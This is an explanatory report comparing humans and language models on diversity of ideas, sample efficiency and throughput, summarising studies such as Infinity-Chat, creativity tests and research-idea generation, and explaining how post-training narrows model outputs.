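# Human advantages over language models: diversity of thought, sample efficiency and throughput

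## The three claims and how each is measured

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do the systems that now write software and prove theorems. People who compare these systems with humans often say that humans have three advantages: they think more differently from one another than models do, they learn from far less data, and there are billions of them, so together they still do more thinking in a day than all the models.

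These claims bear on whether AI can replace human thinkers or only assist them. Suppose a company replaces fifty analysts with fifty copies of one model. If the copies have the same ideas and blind spots, the company gets only one analyst's range of ideas, and it will still want some people for a second opinion. Haipeng Shen, a professor at the University of Hong Kong who has compared human and machine creativity, told HKU Bulletin (2026) that "human diversity is what separates us from machines".

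Sample efficiency matters because a model that needs thousands of worked examples for every new task is better suited to a job that stays the same for years than to one whose problems change every week. A slow learner may still be practical, since developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, as *The data black hole at the center of AI* acknowledges even while arguing that humans are better at learning. Throughput matters because even a model equal to the best human at everything would replace few people if the world's chips could run only ten thousand copies of it.

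In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) count efficient learning among the advantages that people keep. They argue that in joint work with AI, people should shift their focus from throughput to judgement, verification and oversight.

### Making and running a language model

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, though a rare word usually takes several. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and developers use different tokenizers, so their token counts are not exactly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model whose tokenizer can pack a frequent phrase of several words into one token, reports 12.5 trillion training tokens and says the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares. A discrepancy of a fifth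 matters when two quantities differ by a factor of one and a half, but not when they differ by a factor of a thousand.

The model contains a network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, largely determines the values of these weights. The network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would get a higher probability another time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two V4 models and 33 trillion for the larger.

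A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on good examples and reward answers that people prefer. In fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they also reward correct answers. DeepSeek did this less directly, by training a separate specialist model for each field and then training a single model to imitate them all.

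After post-training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still learn a task from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain no demonstration of the task, from one-shot and few-shot prompts, which contain one or several. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests in-context learning by showing a model sentences labeled "foo" for a negative opinion and "bar" for a positive one, then asking it to label a new sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model has to work out their meaning from the demonstrations. It loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone saves the text and pastes it into a later prompt.

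The model's answers also involve chance. At each step the network gives every possible token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. T is the temperature. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and a lower T favours the most likely tokens more heavily. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens, for instance by drawing only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew fifty answers to the same question from each model they tested, using that cut-off and a temperature of 1. Under such settings the wording will nearly always vary, but the ideas may not.

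A model's weights are a very large file, which a company can load onto as many machines as it has chips for. Each machine then runs the same model on a different job. The copies share everything from training, but what one copy reads in its own session does not reach the others. Copies increasingly work as agents, which means that software around the model lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes and work towards a goal for a long time without a person typing instructions.

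### Variety within a model, between models, and in mistakes

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give only a few answers where many good ones exist. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two forms of sameness that could follow from it: intra-model repetition, which is similarity among answers drawn repeatedly from one model, and inter-model homogeneity, which is similarity among answers from different models. Inter-model homogeneity matters to anyone who hopes to get variety by consulting several companies' products.

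To measure either, researchers commonly use another program to turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the model's score on that question is the average similarity over those pairs.

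The right human comparison for fifty answers from one model depends on the purpose of the comparison. One person who answers fifty times remembers the earlier answers and avoids repeating them, whereas a model that starts a fresh session each time has no access to its earlier answers. Fifty people who answer once each are the right match for the worry about culture at large, where fifty users put the same question to the same chatbot and would otherwise have thought for themselves. For a company that wants a list of product names, it is better to compare one employee's list with one list that the model writes in a single session.

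Comparisons should set different models against different people, with the same number of answers from each. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from ecology to measure diversity at three levels: the variety inside each model, the distance between the models' average answers, and the variety of the whole pool. A pool can be varied because each model gives varied answers, or because the models differ from one another even though each repeats itself. The same is true of a group of people. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), the study behind Shen's remark compares average creativity scores and also the diversity across individuals, which the averages don't show.

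Schaeffer and colleagues also insist on a reference point for similarity scores, and they are surely right. A similarity of 0.7 between two answers to the same question does not show that they share an idea, because such answers already share a topic, a rough length and a tone. Nearly any set of answers looks uniform when compared with answers to unrelated questions, which share none of this. A more demanding reference is a pair of answers to the same question with plainly different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. The best reference would be human answers to the same question, since people also repeat each other, as many would by completing "as busy as a" with "bee". Human answers have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but left the data out because they suspected that a language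 model had written most of the submissions.

Variety in errors is something else again. Two models can write in quite different styles and still get the same exam questions wrong. The count here is of shared mistakes: how often both fail on a question, and how often they pick the same wrong answer. A useful summary is the effective number of independent opinions, that is, how many fully independent judges would be worth as much as a given group of correlated ones. In the simplest case, with n judges of equal quality and the same correlation ρ between the errors of any two, it is

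n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2. The fair human comparison is a panel of people with the relevant training. Their errors also correlate, because they went to the same schools and read the same textbooks, so assuming ρ = 0 for them would overstate the human advantage.

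Copies of a single model are the extreme case of low diversity, but they still have some value. The blogger Dmytro Nikolaiev accepts that a thousand copies are less diverse than a thousand different models, but points out that each copy brings fresh attention, which tired people in the middle of a project lack. A second pass by another copy can catch a mistake caused by chance or a muddled session, but it is much less likely to catch one caused by the weights, which all the copies share.

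### Data for a first education, for one more skill, for a new situation

Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The essay *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* describes people as far ahead in sample efficiency, but suggests that the term may be a crude label for several interconnected abilities. At least three of these abilities need separate accounts.

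Data from scratch is the text used to train an untrained network to competence. It can be measured by the size of the text collection or by cumulative exposure, which counts repeated readings. A model that reads a collection of 100 million words ten times has an exposure of a billion words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that the strict English tracks of BabyLM, a competition for models that learn from small amounts of text, limit both. The human comparison is a child from birth. Exposure is the fairer measure for this comparison because estimates of what children hear include repetition. People disagree about what else to count for the child, which might include sights, sounds or whatever evolution built into the brain.

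Researchers who improve training methods often report a data-efficiency multiplier instead of comparing models with children. The multiplier is how many times more data a baseline recipe would need to match a better one. If the baseline needs 500 million tokens to match what the new recipe achieves with 100 million, the multiplier is five. This measures progress in training methods, so the gap between models and human learners has to be measured separately.

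One measure of sample efficiency is how much data an already trained model needs to learn one more skill. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) defines a task's data efficiency as the number of additional training examples a model needs to reach a desired level of performance. The appropriate human comparison is an educated adult learning a new job. This comparison is easier to run fairly because an experimenter can give the person and the model identical material. However, when developers train a model by reward, it may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, so the number of tasks can greatly understate how much the model practiced.

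A model can also learn from experience in a new situation without any change to its weights. This experience can be counted in tokens of context, demonstrations or attempts. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that works in an unfamiliar programming language much as a programmer would, by looking things up in the manual, running bits of code and revising its solution. A full count of its experience would include the pages it opened and the programs it ran. In games, the natural unit is the move. Action efficiency is how few moves a player needs to work out and complete an unfamiliar level, compared with people. The people should again be educated adults, and the game should be new to them too.

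The amount of data a model needs depends on whether we count training from scratch, adding one skill by further training, or starting on a new task from a guide in the prompt. One example is FORM, a notation that particle physicists use for enormous algebraic formulas and that hardly appears in training text. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested several large models by putting the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide, about two printed pages, before each task. One of them, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, was trained from scratch on 32 trillion tokens, more than ten billion times as much text as the two pages it was given to start on FORM. Even with those pages, the large models mostly failed to produce the right output on open-ended tasks. Chargeishvili also trained a much smaller model to use FORM, with 4,633 examples for that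 one skill.

A physics student who opens the FORM manual already has about twenty years of schooling. Comparing the two pages the student reads with the model's 32 trillion training tokens ignores that schooling and overstates the student's sample efficiency. It is just as easy to make the reverse error of comparing two pages given to a model with a child's entire upbringing, which overstates the model's sample efficiency because it ignores the model's training.

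### Words produced, work completed, progress made

Throughput is the total amount of thinking or work that all people, or all running copies of models, do in a day. The simplest way to measure it is to count tokens. OpenAI stated in March 2026 that the API other companies' software uses to call its models handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute, which Lee and colleagues convert to more than 20 trillion a day. A comparable figure for humanity must cover the whole population, and it depends on whether one counts the words people write, the words they speak, or a guess at the words they think.

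Token counts are a poor measure of finished work. They include the input a model reads as well as the text it writes. Many models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the same question may use fifty tokens in one system and fifty thousand in another.

Work completed is closer to what an employer cares about. One unit is the digital worker, which is the share of a company's AI output that equals one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do. The restriction to those tasks matters. The computer scientists Bengio and Conitzer warn in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* that "human-level" can mislead when a machine and people score alike overall but differ widely from one part of the task to another. A million digital workers that can draft contracts but cannot visit a building site are not equivalent to a million employees. The sensible comparison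 is with the days of work that people now spend on those particular tasks.

A looser unit is the agent-workday, which is eight hours of running time by one AI agent. It is easy to collect from a company's records, but it counts time when the agent makes no progress the same as productive time.

Progress is the hardest to count and probably the most important. Its units are theorems proved, better models trained, or months saved in reaching a result. The right comparison is with the same field over the same period without the AI, rather than with one person or the world's population. Nobody can observe that, so estimates rely on past trends or the judgement of people in the field. Progress also doesn't grow in proportion to work. If half the time in a research project goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, a machine that did everything else instantly would only double the project's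 speed, however many tokens it wrote.

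## Infinity-Chat: many models answering the same open questions

Jiang and colleagues tested how varied language models' answers are to questions that people had typed into a chatbot. They published the study in October 2025 and revised it in October 2026, a month after Schaeffer and colleagues criticised several of its claims. The main figures that the critics quoted are unchanged in the revision, but some of the conclusions are softer.

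The questions come from WildChat, a public archive of conversations with chatbots. Jiang and colleagues kept 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 models and used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to sort them. It classified 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that many different answers would be equally valid, and these make up the Infinity-Chat dataset. More than half ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and 15% ask for ideas.

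The main experiments use 100 of these questions. Three people judged each one, and a majority agreed that 89 of them were open-ended. In about 19% of the judgements, however, the person thought the question had fewer than three reasonable answers. The dataset includes a request for another way to say "fingers crossed", where a little repetition between answers is acceptable.

### Repetition within a model and overlap between models

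Jiang and colleagues ran more than 70 models and described 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

Answers from the same model were often very similar. For 79% of model-question pairs, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average was only slightly lower for very open questions, at 0.80 where at least one human judge could imagine more than twenty good answers and 0.84 elsewhere. The researchers also tested rewording, using a model to write four paraphrases of each of 30 questions and putting every version to 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, and answers to different wordings of the same question 0.78, so by this measure two users who phrase a request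 differently will still get rather similar replies.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages for pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe the same imaginary line of phone cases. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because both were Alibaba's Qwen models.

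In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to a question and picked the 50 that were most alike. If each model answered in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from the same model. On average, they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so the models overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

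### A metaphor about time

The study's most famous example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues compressed each answer's embedding from 1,536 numbers to two and plotted the 1,250 answers as points. The plot shows a large cloud of answers around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The first version of the study reported that the answers "form just two primary clusters", but the revised caption describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection".

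That description is better because reducing each answer to two numbers can hide most of the differences between answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two plotted numbers captured only 25 to 41% of the variation. They then had a language model note what each answer compared time to, using 750 answers from the models they tested and 2,150 from 43 of the models in the original study.

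In the original study, the river appears in 90% of answers and weaving in only 3%. In the newer set, the river appears in 81% and the weaver in 14%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Much of the extra variety comes from five models that tended to reply with several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. The models therefore had one dominant idea and several rare ones, which is stronger evidence of sameness on this question than two clusters would have been. But of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, food and the Internet, time produced the least variety within each model, so it was a convenient choice for showing sameness.

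Their more damaging criticism concerns the similarity threshold of 0.8. As a stricter reference, they used pairs of answers with plainly different ideas. The typical similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs of model answers exceeded it, even under a sampling method designed to increase variety. The models' answers do converge, since they exceed the threshold two to three times as often as answers with plainly different ideas, but they converge much less than a comparison with unrelated questions suggests. The revised study calls the unrelated pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale". It also treats training as one remedy among several, whereas the original concluded that the remedy must come from training.

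The problem persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 of them and found an average intra-model similarity of 0.805 across the twelve topics, about the same as the original study found for older models.

### Automatic graders and human disagreement

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of model answers. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and twenty-five chose between the two answers in each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed, as one would expect with jokes and mottoes.

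The researchers compared the average human judgement of each answer with scores from reward models, language models instructed to act as judges, and 56 ordinary language models. Developers train reward models on human preferences and then use them to grade answers during post-training. The ordinary models' scores were based on how predictable an answer was to each model. All three kinds of model agreed less well with people on answers of similar quality and on answers that people disagreed about.

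Part of that drop would happen with any grader. Among answers of nearly equal quality, there is little difference to rank, so random variation in the ratings has more effect. Where 25 people disagree, their average is also less reliable, and a single human rater would probably match it poorly too. The finding still matters for variety, because if people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one higher, training will push the next model towards that one.

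### People on the same tests

Infinity-Chat has thousands of human ratings but no human answers, so it cannot show that people are more varied than models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is a human metaphor for time that goes back to Heraclitus. A crowd of people might favour it as heavily as the models do.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did collect human answers. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based their main comparison on seven models from seven developers. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and write the next word that comes to mind, up to twenty times. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett measured the distance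 between two participants' answers as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, so these gaps are very large. They appeared even though the models were about as original as the people when Wenger and Kenett scored each participant individually, with the models slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on Forward Flow. A model's list of unrelated words may look inventive until it is compared with other models' lists. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and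 colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists.

Wenger and Kenett compared only seven models from 2024, which make 21 pairs. To guard against chatbot-written answers in their online human sample, they compared it with older answers that other researchers had collected in person, and found broadly similar variety. They also told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score. On Alternative Uses, this raised the average distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between humans.

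Patel and colleagues followed the trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the 100 Infinity-Chat questions and the Alternative Uses Test. They compared only models of roughly the same age from different companies. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest on Alternative Uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat questions. To check that no company with many models was driving the result, they recalculated the trend 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and it was downward every time.

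Patel and colleagues had no human sample, but they used the same embedding program as Wenger and Kenett, whose human participants scored 0.74 on Alternative Uses. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different objects and prepared the text differently. It still suggests that the gap between people and models on this test has widened since 2023, unless people have become more alike at the same pace. Patel and colleagues have not yet ruled out changes in answer length as a cause. The much smaller shift on ordinary questions deserves as much attention as the larger one.

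Average distance is also a poor measure of which human ideas the models miss. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) therefore measures coverage, the share of human answers that lie close to at least one model answer, and compares it with the coverage of a second human sample of the same size. The tasks were Alternative Uses, Divergent Association and Harry Potter fan fiction. The second human sample covered about 89% of the first on every task, while five small open models at a temperature of 1 covered between 50 and 55% on average. The ratio depends heavily on the threshold for counting two answers as close, but the models covered less than the second human sample at every threshold tested.

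The models missed mainly the unusual answers. In the fan fiction, the passages they missed more often contained characters from outside the Harry Potter world or fragmentary prose. A model's answer was more likely than a new person's answer to fall inside the range of the human sample, because people gave more unusual answers. When Yang and colleagues pooled the output of several models, each added model reached fewer new human answers than the one before, and the whole pool still covered less than a single human sample. The largest model they tested was far smaller than a leading commercial one, but larger models had no consistent advantage within the families they tested.

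People do not always give more varied answers than models. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), human participants gave the most varied completions of unfinished sentences, but Gemini 2.5 at one high-temperature setting gave more varied word associations. For fiction, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes earlier results on creativity and diversity as often contradictory.

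### Similar wording and similar ideas

Embeddings respond to phrasing as well as meaning, and models have a characteristic style, which could make their ideas look more alike than they are. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) illustrates this with ideas for fitness products. Two people advised eating fruit every day, in different words, and their answers had a similarity of 0.37. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, even though the products are different, because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

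Other comparisons can mislead in the same way. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human essays with about 800 by models on the same prompts. Measured with an embedding of meaning, the average distance between essays is almost the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824). Measured with an embedding of style, it is 0.348 for people and only 0.089 for models. The near-tie on meaning is weak evidence of equal diversity, because each set mixes essays on different topics, which alone keeps the average distance high. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares survey answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. A typical model answer touched on four themes and a typical human answer on one, yet the model answers were more similar to one another. If a model covers the same themes every time, each answer is broad but further answers add little.

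Wording accounts for part of the measured gap. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word uses for an object, where style can hardly vary, the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still large.

Deng and colleagues went further and dropped embeddings from their main measure. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one after another, and ran 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o in the same way. A language model then sorted every idea by activity, psychological need and product form, which allow 810 combinations. The people's ideas fell into 208 of these and GPT-4o's into 89. The people's ideas therefore did vary more in meaning, although embedding measures made the difference look two to three times as large in standardised terms.

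The same experiment supports the objection that one person asked fifty times would also repeat themselves, about as much as a single chatbot session does. Within a session, each further idea added an average of about one new category, out of a possible three, for both people (1.020) and GPT-4o (1.023).

People and models differ in how varied their first ideas are. Deng and colleagues drew many random groups of ten people or ten model sessions and looked only at the first idea from each. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Every idea belongs to three categories, so ten copies of the same idea would score 3, and the newer model was close to that minimum. This is how the model behaves by default, and a suitable procedure with varied personas raised its score above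 the human level.

Opinion surveys are not creative tasks, but they fit the pattern in the product ideas. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses 2,057 people's answers to 49 survey questions, each asked twice. After the average answer to each question is subtracted, about 61% of the remaining variation comes from stable differences between people, either across all questions or on particular ones. People often repeat their first answer when asked again, and most of the variety comes from asking somebody else. The human advantage comes from groups, so a company that has one employee brainstorm alongside its chatbot gets only a small part of it.

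### What happens to the people who use the models

If many people take their ideas from the same few models, they may lose some of this variety. Measurements of model output cannot show whether this happens. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that people crowd around popular ideas even without AI, so researchers have to measure how much extra crowding the shared tool causes.

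In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an experiment on very short stories. They randomly assigned 293 people to write alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which meant suitability for publication, by 9.0%. Writers with low scores on a creativity test gained the most, while those with high scores gained almost nothing.

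The stories written with AI help were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when the writer had one AI idea available and by 0.72 with five. Stories by unaided writers spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Each idea was only three sentences long, and the writers still had to write the story themselves. If the model wrote the draft as well, the stories would presumably be even more alike.

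Yang and colleagues cite two other experiments from that period with similar results. Anderson and colleagues found that people using ChatGPT produced more similar ideas, and Padmakumar and He found less diversity in argumentative essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), analysed more than 41 million research papers. According to Deng and colleagues, it found that AI tools made individual researchers more productive while the scientific community explored a narrower range of topics. The study covers real careers on a scale that no experiment can reach, but it supports the worry about chatbots only indirectly. Scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those who adopt it may already work in crowded, data-rich fields.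 "AI tools" is also a wider category than language models.

Two reviews from the autumn of 2026 still rely on the story experiment. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* concludes that AI can be "a creative equalizer and a creative homogenizer at the same time", because it improves weaker contributors' work while many people draw on the same patterns. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* places more emphasis on how people use the tools, including their expertise and how much they rely on the model's output.

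It is less clear whether people themselves come to think more alike or only hand in more similar work. Jiang and colleagues point to measurable shifts in human writing style since ChatGPT spread, but these could mean that models wrote more of what people published. Doshi and Hauser collected one story from each writer, so their experiment cannot show what those writers would have written later without help. To find out, researchers would have to follow regular users for months and then test them without the chatbot.

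## Four thousand research ideas from one model

Variety matters more in research than in product names, because a laboratory gains little from having the same idea twice. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals by researchers with proposals by a language model, and counted how often the model repeated itself. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, so its scores are out of date, but later models still favour a narrow range of ideas.

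The proposals were for projects in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Each concerned better ways of prompting a model, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias, writing code or staying factual. Forty-nine researchers, most of them doctoral students, each wrote one proposal within ten days for $300, and the five best-scoring writers earned another $1,000 each. For each human proposal, the model wrote one on the same topic. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts could not reliably tell which of the rewritten proposals were human. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

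The model's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' averaged 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three different tests. The researchers' proposals scored slightly higher for feasibility, 6.61 to 6.34, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the model and 4.68 for the researchers.

The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had ever worked on, or about the middle. The model's ideas, by contrast, had been selected from many. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

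The selection began with 4,000 short ideas on each topic. A program collected up to 120 relevant papers. Each request to the model included ten of these papers, six worked examples, and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. An idea counted as a duplicate if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and their total number eventually levelled off.

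Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran the same program with 500 ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones. They used different topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that generating eight times as many ideas yields less than 50% more distinct ones.

The 5% figure depends on the threshold, which Si and colleagues chose by looking at examples, and proposals on one narrow topic resemble each other anyway. A thousand researchers who each wrote four ideas for reducing bias through prompting would repeat one another too, but Si and colleagues did not measure how often, so there is no human rate to compare with the 5%.

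### Carrying out the ideas

Because a proposal can sound good but produce poor results, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas from the first study in a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Each expert chose a topic and received a random idea on it. 19 experts received a human idea and 24 received one of the model's. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. 58 new reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a human or the model.

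| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, a statistically significant difference in each case. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the lead look stronger, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but it doesn't settle whether the researchers' ideas were better. The experts spent somewhat longer on the human ideas (113 hours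 against 94), though reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups.

Novelty dropped even though the method stayed the same, possibly because some of the AI ideas were less new than they looked. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and look for the sources. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals from Si and colleagues' program. The experts found that 24% of the 50 copied their method from earlier work, or borrowed heavily from it without credit, in cases confirmed by researchers whose work had been used. These included two of the four sample proposals that Si and colleagues had published. The experts didn't do the same search for human proposals, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers would have done better.

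Newer models write more convincing proposals, but they still favour a few kinds of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, showed nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies, and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the method they used.

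Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from the observation that separate lines of work should be connected. Among the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share ranged from 47.1% to 64.2%. In a closer analysis of two models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of their ideas and 2% of the human ones. Replacing one part of an existing method was more common among the human ideas, at 9.1% compared with 0.9% for the two models. The automatic grader scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly higher than the human papers on how precisely it identified the specific obstacle to progress. However, about 35% of its ideas would have to address a different kind of gap to match the human mix.

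Longer reasoning made this worse in both models that Chen and colleagues tested. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 50% to 71% for a small Qwen model and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Letting models read the full earlier papers did not help either.

The human ideas in this comparison had passed peer review, which may weed out vague plans to combine one thing with another, but nobody had filtered the models' ideas. The study also compares each model with thousands of research teams, which is fair only for asking whether one model could supply the ideas of a whole research field.

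### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Some of the repetition goes back to the people who rate answers during post-training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Of two equally good answers they will lean towards the more conventional one, and a reward model that learns from their choices acquires the same leaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the learned reward for an answer y to a prompt x, leaving aside a noise term, as

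r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the pretrained model would give that answer, which is used to measure how typical the text is. α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, with zero meaning no preference. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

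Training then searches for the model π that earns the highest average reward after a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far π has moved from the pretrained model. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The best solution to this problem has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If we put the reward from above into this formula, the typicality term becomes π_ref raised to the power α/β. It multiplies the π_ref that is already there, which gives

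π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Suppose the pretrained model gives three equally good answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Two users who ask the same question would get the same answer 38% of the time before this training and 64% of the time after it, although no answer has become better or worse.

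A reward that doesn't favor typical text can also narrow a model's output. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that when the penalty is weak, this kind of training turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, a penalty weight β of 0.1 makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a β of 0.02 makes it about 150 times as likely. The model can therefore end up giving one answer almost every time when only a slight majority of raters preferred it.

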